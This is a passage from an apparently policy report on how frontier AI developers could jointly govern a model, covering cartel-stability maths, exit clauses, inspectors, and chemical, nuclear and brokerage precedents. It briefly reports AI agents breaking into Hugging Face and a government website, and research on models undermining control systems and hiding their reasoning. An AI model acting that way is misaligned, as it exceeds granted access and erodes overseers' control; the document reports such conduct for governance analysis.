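
If the rival offered $7 billion, A and B should let C go. Matching the offer would leave them with $5 billion, less than they could earn on their own. The firms' combined earnings would also rise from $12 billion to $13 billion after the split, so a departure doesn't always mean that the agreement has failed. But these figures don't include effects on the public. If the rival's model has weaker safeguards, C's move could harm the public even if every firm benefits.

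C has a reason to exaggerate the rival's offer. A and B could ask for a right to match, under which C must show them any genuine offer and give them 30 days to equal it. This would stop C from inventing offers, but it would also discourage real ones, since a rival would win C only by offering more than A and B thought worth matching.

### Joining a project whose result is free

The participation condition is harder to meet when the partners plan to publish their model, because any firm can wait and download it. NAVER Cloud (2026) said it joined the Nemotron Coalition because frontier models are becoming harder for any company to build alone. NVIDIA's Kari Briski made much the same argument at the launch, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This is a good reason to want the model to exist, but it doesn't explain why a firm would help build it.

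Suppose the finished model is worth $50 million to a start-up that contributes nothing, and contributing would cost the start-up $10 million in data and staff time. It should join only if its contribution makes the model worth at least $60 million to it, perhaps because the developers then train the model on tasks the start-up's customers care about. Joining may also bring valuable publicity. H Company (2026), a French start-up whose models operate computers, announced that joining the coalition strengthened its position as one of Europe's most promising companies in its field.

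Joining also commits a firm to little, because NVIDIA doesn't clearly require members to contribute anything or to give up their own models. Firms therefore have hardly any reason to refuse, and one that loses interest can stop contributing without leaving. This makes membership of the coalition weak evidence that a firm is doing much for the model.

### Keeping an agreement over time

A firm can also stay in a group and secretly break its rules. Suppose the three firms agree to limit session length, but C sells unlimited sessions to its best customers. C gains if it earns more before the others notice than it loses afterwards.

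Let s be C's yearly gain from complying, d its yearly gain while cheating undetected, p its yearly gain after cooperation ends, and k the number of years before the others find out. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight C puts on next year's gain. If δ is 0.9, C values a dollar next year as much as 90 cents today.

If C complies forever, its gains are worth s/(1 − δ) in total. If it cheats, it earns d for k years and p in every year after that, which is worth [d(1 − δ^k) + pδ^k]/(1 − δ). Compliance pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

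δ^k ≥ (d − s)/(d − p)

Suppose firm C earns $3 billion a year while complying, $8 billion while cheating and $1 billion after the others expel it. If the others discover the cheating after one year, C's annual discount factor δ must be at least 5/7, or about 0.71, for it to keep complying.

| Situation | s | d | p | Years to detection | Lowest δ at which C complies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
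| Quick detection | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Basic case | 3 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Slow detection | 3 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 0.92 |
| Larger prize | 3 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Larger prize, slow detection | 3 | 20 | 1 | 4 | 0.97 |
| Cheater keeps part of its lead | 3 | 8 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Cheater keeps enough to match its old gain | 3 | 8 | 3 | 1 | None |

A company that wants a 10 per cent yearly return has a discount factor (δ) of about 0.91. It would comply easily in the basic case, but it would cheat if detection took four years. Faster detection therefore makes cheating much less attractive, even if the penalty stays the same.

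The agreement is much harder to keep if C expects cheating to give it a lead so large that its rivals can't catch up. First, C gains more by cheating. If d rises from 8 to 20, δ must be at least 0.89 even when the others find out after one year. Second, the threat of expulsion deters C less, because a firm that is far ahead may no longer need its partners. Once p is as high as s, C will cheat however patient it is.

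Expecting someone else to get a decisive lead has a similar effect. Suppose that each year, whatever C does, there is a 25 per cent chance that another developer pulls so far ahead that the agreement stops mattering. C then multiplies its δ of 0.91 by 0.75, which gives 0.68, so it will cheat even in the basic case. A firm can behave this way without being greedy or short-sighted, simply because it believes the partnership won't last.

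C's outside offer also affects its compliance. If the rival would still pay C $4 billion a year after its expulsion, p is 4. Matching the offer meets the participation condition, but C can then cheat without risk because it would earn just as much elsewhere. If A and B pay it $5 billion, C will comply as long as δ is at least 0.75. They would still keep $7 billion, which is more than they could earn without C. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz made the same point about wages in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984). Employers in their model pay more than the market rate so that workers have something to lose if caught shirking.

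James Friedman worked out the general theory in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible, but each firm must also expect the others to comply. Ending cooperation hurts A and B too, so after catching C cheating they may prefer to accept an apology, and C may count on this. A fixed end date also undermines the threat. If everyone knows that the agreement ends in 2030, nobody has anything to lose by cheating in the last year. The firms then expect no cooperation in 2030 whatever they do in 2029, so the threat fails in 2029 as well, and so on back to the start. Firms that want the threat to work should renew the contract well before it expires.

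There is some evidence that real partnerships follow this logic. In *Strategic Alliance Structuring* (1993), Arvind Parkhe surveyed executives about alliances between companies and found that these tended to perform better when the partners expected to work together for a long time and could easily see what each other was doing. But the executives judged both the conditions and the results, and people in a successful alliance are likely to expect it to last.

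### Why some groups stay small

A firm sometimes gains most by staying outside the group while others join. Suppose ten developers consider a safety rule that would cost each participating firm $250 million a year. Each firm that follows the rule makes attacks and public backlash less likely, which is worth $100 million a year to each of the ten, including those that ignore it. If all ten follow the rule, each gains $750 million a year after costs. If one ignores it while the other nine follow it, that firm gains $900 million. If only one follows it, that firm loses $150 million.

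Claude d'Aspremont, Alexis Jacquemin and colleagues proposed two tests for such groups in *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (1983), a study of price cartels. A group is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. In this example, only a group of three passes both tests. Each member gains $50 million. If one left, the other two would lose money on the rule and give it up, so no member gains by leaving. Each of the seven outsiders gains $300 million without paying anything, but would gain only $150 million if it joined, so it stays out.

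Three firms achieve only 30 per cent of what all ten could achieve together, and adding more developers to the industry would not enlarge the group. Scott Barrett found a similar pattern for environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). In his model, a treaty can attract many countries only when full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation.

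Benefits reserved for members can overcome this free riding. If each firm that follows the rule also receives $200 million a year in benefits that outsiders can't get, every firm prefers to be a member, and all ten join. But a private benefit of only $100 million shrinks the stable group from three firms to two. Two firms can then afford to continue alone, so the third leaves because its departure will no longer end the rule.

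Some benefits grow with membership, such as shared information about attacks. Suppose each member's information is worth $30 million a year to every other member. A group of three is still stable, because it has too little information to attract a fourth. But once seven firms belong, each wants to stay and the outsiders want to join. The same rule can therefore produce a group of three or ten, depending on whether enough firms start together.

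The Frontier Model Forum offers this kind of benefit. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* names six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in 2024. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities. They have tried this sharing among themselves first.

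The agreement is also meant to limit what firms risk by taking part. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, so a firm that reveals a weakness doesn't give its rivals commercial help. The Forum warns that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It reports "concrete" improvements at member firms in the first year but doesn't describe any of them, so it is hard to judge how much membership is worth. The brief also doesn't mention a minimum contribution. Without one, a member could learn from the others and share very little.

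Thomas (2026) writes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that every major frontier lab except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to the Forum. This depends on which labs count as major, since none of the six members is Chinese or European. It is unclear why xAI is not a member. The company may see no point in joining when it can read the Forum's publications for free, or it may disagree with the Forum's approach or dislike working with OpenAI, Musk's longstanding opponent.

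The Forum was founded without binding rules, so joining costs far less than the $250 million a year in the example. Its high membership therefore doesn't show that the firms have overcome free riding. This roughly matches Barrett's model, in which many parties join because the agreement requires little of them. A rule that delayed every member's releases would be a much better test of whether firms free ride.

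One of Anthropic's own commitments suggests how such a test might go. Early in 2026 the company dropped a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the example, Anthropic would be the single firm that follows the rule and loses $150 million. Its explanation fits the theory, but Thomas goes too far in concluding that competition left the company no choice, because a firm can choose to accept a loss.

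Thomas would make membership compulsory by law, as it is for American stockbrokers. A developer could then stay out only by giving up the American market, which few would choose. Compulsory membership would end free riding among the firms the law covers, perhaps a dozen by his estimate. It would also take away a member's power to leave in protest at a bad rule. A foreign developer that doesn't need American customers could still stay out.

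### Terms for leaving

Firms that can't rely on a law have to write their own incentives into the contract. They can make membership more valuable or leaving more expensive, but most of these terms have drawbacks, sometimes for people outside the group.

Exclusive access is the simplest reason to join. Members might receive a new model three months before anyone else, or pay less to use it. Anthropic's Glasswing partners, for example, could use a model that the company had not released to the public. This advantage ends when a competitor sells something as good or the group publishes the weights. Exclusive safety warnings would be as dangerous as the original secrecy in Glasswing, because a technique for getting around refusals may work on outsiders' models too. The Forum plans to extend its information sharing to other frontier companies, which makes membership less exclusive but is better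 for safety. Groups should reserve commercial benefits for members and share urgent warnings with everyone.

An exit fee directly raises the cost of leaving. When C leaves, A and B's earnings fall from $9 billion to $6 billion a year, so the contract could charge C that $3 billion difference for each year left on the contract. C would then leave only for an offer above $6 billion a year, which is when the firms together would earn more by separating. A much higher fee would keep C in the group even when it could do more good elsewhere, and would make C hesitate to join. American courts also generally refuse to enforce a penalty far above the likely damage.

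The exit fee could also stop a firm that wants to leave because its partners ignored a serious warning. The contract should waive the fee in that case, but any departing firm could then claim a safety concern to avoid paying. A reasonable compromise would be to waive it only if the firm recorded its objection before the release and an independent reviewer agrees that the danger was serious.

Notice periods give the remaining firms time to find a replacement, and sometimes give both sides time to reconsider. One example is OpenAI's contract with Cursor, although it covers the supply of models and not joint governance. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. SpaceX, which owns xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI cancelled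 two weeks later, as it announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026).

OpenAI said it doubted that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because it believed Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It proposed to end access on 12 November, giving developers 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. It also decided not to give Cursor any new models in the meantime. Without such a restriction, a departing partner can keep collecting valuable technology until the last day of its notice period.

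OpenAI never cut off the SpaceX-owned coding tool's access to its models. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement with stronger protections for OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The tool, by then called Grok Build, also gets OpenAI's more advanced models. Neither company disclosed the financial terms. OpenAI hasn't explained its decision, but Clubic relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public and that SpaceX wanted to keep a popular feature. If they are right, both companies preferred continuing to their alternatives.

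The three firms would need a similar clause. If a competitor of A bought C, that competitor would control the servers that hold the weights and could learn a lot about how A trains its models. A and B should have the right to remove C within, say, 60 days of the purchase, and C should have to tell them about the sale before it closes.

The contract must also settle who may use the weights after a firm leaves. If C may keep a copy and go on selling the service, it has a better alternative to staying and will leave more readily. A and B also couldn't repair or switch off C's copy. If C must delete its copy, the others have to trust that it did, and C's engineers will still know what they learned.

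Giving a departing firm nothing is risky for B. Before the project starts, A and C need B, because they could earn only $5 billion a year without it. Once B has handed over its data and finished the safety training, they could earn nearly the full $12 billion from the current model without B. They could then cut B's pay to almost nothing, because B would get nothing by leaving. B will expect this and either refuse to join or hold back its best data. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) analyses this problem and argues that ownership protects a party that has to invest before it can settle every detail by contract.

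B could instead ask for continued payments whenever the others use its work, or for a licence to the version it helped train. Payments are safer because they don't create another copy of the model. If B gets a licence, it should have to keep the agreed safeguards and obey a withdrawal order even after it leaves. A departing firm should also remain responsible for decisions it made as a member. Otherwise, firms would have an incentive to leave just after a dangerous launch to avoid responsibility for it.

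A minimum-participation clause suspends a rule unless enough firms follow it. If the ten developers in the earlier example agree that the rule lapses unless all ten take part, a firm that leaves gives up $750 million and gets nothing. Without the clause, it would have gained $900 million from the other nine. The clause therefore removes the reason to free-ride, but it also lets any firm demand a special payment from the others in return for taking part.

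If one of the ten firms leaves, the other nine may not enforce the clause that ends the agreement. Each would gain $650 million by continuing, so they would want to waive the clause, and the leaver may expect them to. A lower minimum number of members is less fragile. With a minimum of seven, the rule stays in force if three firms refuse to join, though those three benefit from it without following it. For a safety rule, it also seems wrong to drop every protection because one developer left. The firms could apply the clause only to the most expensive duties and keep basic tests and warnings in force.

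### Partnerships in other industries

Seung Ho Park and Michael Russo followed roughly 200 electronics joint ventures in *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation* (1996) and found that those between direct competitors were more likely to fail. Bruce Kogut's *The Stability of Joint Ventures* (1989) suggests that other dealings between the partners, such as supply or licensing contracts, could help, because ventures with these ties tended to last longer. A firm that has several dealings with the same partner has more to lose by cheating in one of them.

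Joint ventures can also end because they succeed. In *Joint Ventures and the Option to Expand and Acquire* (1991), Kogut found that one partner was more likely to buy out the other when the venture's market grew faster than expected. A joint venture lets a firm test a new market before it commits more money, and a good result makes full ownership attractive. If the three firms' model sells far better than they expected, A may try to buy the whole project. Their contract should also cover what happens to B's and C's safety vetoes if A buys them out.

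In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara used patents to measure the results of government-sponsored research groups in Japan. Groups did better when members could learn a lot from one another and worked on basic research, and somewhat worse when members sold competing products. This is mildly encouraging for Noetra, since Honda and SoftBank mostly sell different things, but less so for a group of frontier developers that all sell chatbots and coding tools.

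Competitors can cooperate if they choose the right task. Fourteen American chip makers founded SEMATECH in 1987, with government money, to improve manufacturing. *SEMATECH and Collaborative Research* (1994), by Peter Grindley, David Mowery and Brian Silverman, describes how the group later put more of its effort into helping the companies that supply chip-making equipment. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992 and Harris left the next year, but the other 11 stayed. Better equipment helped most members without forcing them to reveal how they designed their own chips, though it was worth less to firms that had joined for something else. Shared safety tests might similarly help AI developers without forcing them to reveal how they build their models.

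These studies cover ventures that firms chose to form, so they can't show how a compulsory group would perform. They also mostly measure survival or patents rather than safety. A partnership can last for decades with weak safety rules, and a breakup over a dangerous release may mean that the partnership's safeguards worked.

### Who is still in the Nemotron Coalition

The Nemotron Coalition has grown since its launch. NVIDIA announced in June 2026 that H Company, NAVER Cloud, Nous Research and Prime Intellect were joining. The table compares the members with the six firms that Tom's Hardware named in December as partners in building Nemotron 4 Super.

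| When the firm joined | Among the six names | Not among the six names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 (founding members) | Mistral AI, Perplexity | Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Reflection AI, Sarvam, Thinking Machines Lab |
| June 2026 | H Company, NAVER, Nous Research | Prime Intellect |
| Not in either group | Baseten | |

The seven firms in the last column have not necessarily left. Tom's Hardware gives examples from a longer list, and a member could be working on a later model or contributing something that NVIDIA didn't mention. Some have clearly stayed on good terms with NVIDIA. LangChain, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab joined its separate alliance for open-source security tools in July, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia's New AI Security Alliance Unites Microsoft, SpaceX, IBM*.

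Cursor has a much better outside option than it did when it joined in March as an independent company. It now belongs to SpaceX, and Cursor's *Joining SpaceX* says this gives it access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips and the means to build stronger models. The two companies had already released a model together in July, before the purchase closed. Cursor therefore needs a shared base model less and has more reason to keep its best evaluation data for its own models.

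But Cursor doesn't appear to have announced that it was leaving the coalition, and NVIDIA doesn't appear to have removed it. SpaceX also joined NVIDIA's security alliance in July, which makes a quarrel seem less likely. Cursor may still be contributing, or it may have stopped without saying so publicly. Either way, it could download Nemotron 4 because the model is open.

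## How members are checked and penalised

A broken safety promise is even harder for outsiders to spot than a member that has stopped contributing. Slow detection encourages cheating, so a group needs somebody to look for violations of its rules and somebody with the power to punish them.

### From rule to penalty

Suppose firms A, B and C adopt the session cap, which requires C to end every customer session after four hours. The rule has to be precise enough for an inspector to check. If it is carelessly worded, C could obey it without making anybody safer, because customers could paste the old conversation into a new session and carry on. The firms should therefore count two such sessions as one.

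C then reports every month how many sessions ran over the limit and why. These reports take little effort and catch honest mistakes, especially if the firms are lenient about violations that C reports itself. They don't reveal violations that C hides or hasn't noticed.

An inspector therefore checks C's logs. If one session in 1,000 breaks the cap, a random sample of 1,000 sessions has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one violation, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance. These figures hold only if the inspector draws the sample from complete logs. If C picks the sample, or runs its best customers' sessions on a server that the inspector doesn't know about, the chance could be zero however large the sample is.

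C should see a draft of any finding and have perhaps two weeks to correct errors, because a software fault can look the same in the logs as a secret exemption for a big customer, and only the exemption is cheating. If C still disagrees, it needs to be able to appeal to someone other than the inspector, and also not to A or B, since they might gain from C's punishment. The cap should stay in force during the appeal, because otherwise C would appeal every finding to buy time.

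The right penalty depends on how likely firm C is to get caught. If C earns an extra $50 million from unlimited sessions and has an even chance of escaping detection, any fine below $100 million leaves it better off on average. If the chance of detection is one in four, the fine must be at least $200 million. The economist Gary Becker set out this logic in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In practice, groups hesitate to impose huge fines or expel a partner they need, so C is more likely to believe they will impose smaller penalties. These could start with extra monitoring at C's expense, followed by a loss of revenue, with suspension only for deliberate or repeated violations.

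Finally, the firms publish what C did, what it paid and how it fixed the problem. Customers and insurers can then react, which might cost C more than the fine. Until the repair is in place, the firms can withhold technical details that would help an attacker.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes similar steps for a whole industry. A private self-regulatory organisation, funded by the industry and overseen by a government agency, would write and enforce rules for its members. Its technical staff would draft the rules, and its board and the agency would approve them. Separate enforcement staff would audit developers from data selection to monitoring after release, including models they use only internally. A developer that contests a finding would first try to settle, then go to formal adjudication, and could appeal to the board, the agency and finally a federal court.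 The organisation could order extra tests or stricter monitoring, while the agency would handle suspensions and large fines.

### Choosing the inspector

The table compares five possible inspectors. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has much the same access to a firm's systems and staff as an employee.

| Inspector | Access | Independence | Cost | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
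| The firm itself | Complete | None | Low | Whatever its staff overlook or its managers would rather not record |
| A rival | Usually the public product, sometimes with filters off | Independent of the firm, but may gain from its embarrassment | Mostly staff time | Training, internal models, and flaws that both firms share |
| A paid auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Weak if the firm chooses and pays it | Fees | Anything outside the contract |
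| An embedded evaluator | Internal models, records and some staff | Depends on who pays and who can remove it | Scarce experts for months, plus security | Whatever the firm withholds |
| A government agency | Potentially the widest, if the law compels it | Independent of the firm, but open to political pressure | High, for taxpayers or through a levy | New techniques, if it can't hire enough experts |

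Self-inspection failed during Irregular's hacking tests, when neither Anthropic nor the affected companies noticed the break-ins at first. Hiring an outside auditor doesn't necessarily help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, describes an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so the results don't show which mattered most, but a group of AI firms could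 easily copy all of them.

A government agency needs a law before it can demand access. Australia announced plans for a frontier AI regulator on 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), developers would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly, or face "significant penalties". There is no draft law, threshold or starting date yet. The government also hasn't promised to limit how it will use incident reports, which could lead companies to report as little as they can.

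### Rivals testing each other's models

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some external filters relaxed. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other's AI Models*, the Claude models were good at following instructions in the right order of priority and at keeping hidden instructions secret. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals. The Claude models often declined to answer factual questions, while the OpenAI models answered more often but also made more things up, particularly when they couldn't browse the web.

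The main benefit was that each company's models faced tests that its own staff hadn't designed. But customers were already using these models, and neither company could have delayed the other's releases. OpenAI also stressed that the companies weren't ranking each other's models. The tests weren't built for ranking, but two companies that expect to test each other again also have a reason to be polite. If ten companies were paired at random, a harsh tester would have less reason to fear retaliation.

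The two companies don't appear to have announced a second exchange. Amazon's work on Fable 5 was a one-sided version of such an exchange, and it led to the model's suspension. A firm that knows its model could be suspended this way may be less willing to let a partner test its next one.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, and a researcher from another non-profit investigate. They had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

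In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same on 12 September, with "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published seven principles for assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

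Six people from Apollo Research are to spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine the systems that control them and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's arrangement to contract work, which seems fair.

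None of the four assessors has the same access as an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

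Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the terms. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, it may publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and it will give the complete report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The right to disclose refusals is valuable because a long list of them would be informative even if the report itself was bland.

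As thezvi noticed, none of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This is the gap that matters most for joint governance. The assessors test models, which is useful, but a partner such as A would also want to know whether C ran the tests it promised and whether anybody overruled the results.

Anthropic chose staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and is paying for their work itself. According to CNBC, Anthropic said publicly that there was no settled way to fund such evaluations and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The Gujarat experiment supports funding them from a central pool. The evaluators will also need to grow, since METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff to deal with companies that employ thousands. Donors had promised it about $71 million by August,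 though.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was its technical contact for the outside team.

Both men believe they lost their jobs because of how they dealt with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to these evaluators, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property. Korbak wrote that he got no details and nothing in writing. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She replied that she had once needed the access for her work and couldn't get the IT department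 to remove it.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in the three researchers' open letter, which urged it to keep working with outside researchers. In a statement to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company said an investigation had confirmed the violations, but it hasn't published the evidence. METR declined to comment.

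Outsiders can't settle this from what the two sides have published. A developer has a legitimate interest in stopping leaks, and some information about a frontier model would be dangerous in the wrong hands. But even if OpenAI was right about all three, the dismissals probably made other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Balesni says former colleagues are afraid to speak. The three firms could avoid much of this by listing in advance what employees may tell an inspector, giving written reasons for any dismissal that involves such contact, and letting someone outside the company review the dismissal.

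### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Other industries have decades of experience with these problems. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association for chemical makers responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes that every member had to adopt. Members reported their own progress, and for more than a decade the association neither required outside inspections nor expelled companies that did badly.

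Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using federal data on toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members, and members improved no faster than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because some companies join to improve their reputation and then do little.

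Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) that members' plants released about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) they found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69 per cent, plausibly because an explosion costs the plant's owner a great deal and embarrasses the whole industry, whereas few people notice slightly higher emissions. AI developers might likewise work hard to prevent a spectacular attack but neglect harms that build up slowly.

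The association began to require certification by outside auditors in the mid-2000s, after the period these studies cover. Evidence from other programmes suggests that such changes can help. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003) and found that one with a real threat of expulsion attracted cleaner companies. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that relies on outside audits. They found that certified American plants complied better with air-pollution law than they would have without certification. However, the certificate confirms only that a plant has a system for managing pollution, and a plant with an excellent system can still pollute heavily.

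### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to it. Roughly every two years, a team of about 20 people, some on loan from other utilities, spends two weeks at each plant. They watch the operators work, interview staff and review maintenance. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

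The public never sees INPO's ratings, but chief executives meet each year and learn how their plants compare with those of their peers. The operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. In its 2011 report, the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill described this system as a possible model for offshore drilling. At the time, INPO had about 400 staff and an annual budget of around $100 million.

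Joseph Rees's book on the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explains why operators welcomed competitors' engineers. They believed that another serious accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry, so each had a stake in how the worst plant was run. But peer pressure had limits. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The owner acted only after the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, closed the plant in 1987 on learning that operators slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

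Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO probably contributed, but the regulator also tightened its rules and the plants improved their equipment in those years. Inspectors from both INPO and the federal regulator missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through the reactor's lid down to a thin steel lining.

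### FINRA and American stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Most firms must join because Congress has generally required brokers to belong to such a body since 1983, and FINRA now has more than 3,200 members (Joseph Hoefer of the public-affairs firm Monument Advocacy, *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, Washington Examiner, 2026). Members pay for it through a charge on their revenue and fees on trades and staff registration. Its budget is well over $1 billion a year. FINRA keeps the fines it collects, but its policy is to ignore them when setting staff pay, so that examiners don't profit from finding violations.

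The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals and can change the rules itself. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Expulsion is FINRA's strongest penalty. In a case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court held in 2024 that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the merits. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a lower court rejected Alpine's broader challenge.

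FINRA also publishes brokers' disciplinary records. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, 2019) used such records and found that about 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year. Publication therefore works only if customers and employers act on it. FINRA can miss misconduct outside its authority. It and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, partly because he ran it through an advisory business that they had no power to inspect.

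### What would work for a handful of AI firms

The nuclear industry was held together by the fear that one company's failure would hurt the rest, and AI developers share some of that fear. The Hugging Face attack damaged public trust in all AI developers, and California has sued OpenAI over it and other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But an AI developer can win customers when a rival has to withdraw a model, whereas nuclear utilities mostly sold power in separate regions and gained nothing from a neighbour's trouble. AI developers also have trade secrets to protect, so they would find it hard to accept inspectors on loan from competitors and would have to use outside evaluators instead.

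The number of members also affects how well penalties work. FINRA can expel one brokerage and still have more than 3,000 others to pay its costs. If six developers funded an AI body equally, expelling one would cut the body's income by a sixth, and the other five might hesitate for that reason alone. One advantage of a small group is that every chief executive would know who had a bad rating.

Frontier AI models are harder to assess than members' conduct in any of the three industries. A nuclear inspector can count emergency shutdowns, and a broker's examiner can check whether customers' money is where it should be. There is no settled science of assessing frontier models, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They recommend certifying a developer's processes and monitoring continuously, because a test result goes out of date when the model changes.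 Inspections every two years would be far too infrequent for models that change every few months. But a process certificate, like ISO 14001, doesn't show that the results are good, so inspectors should also test the models directly and without warning.

Mandatory membership and a strong agency ready to step in should transfer well to joint governance of a frontier AI model, but only a government can provide them. Insurance incentives could also transfer once an insurer is willing to cover the largest risks.

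### Supporters and critics of a FINRA for AI

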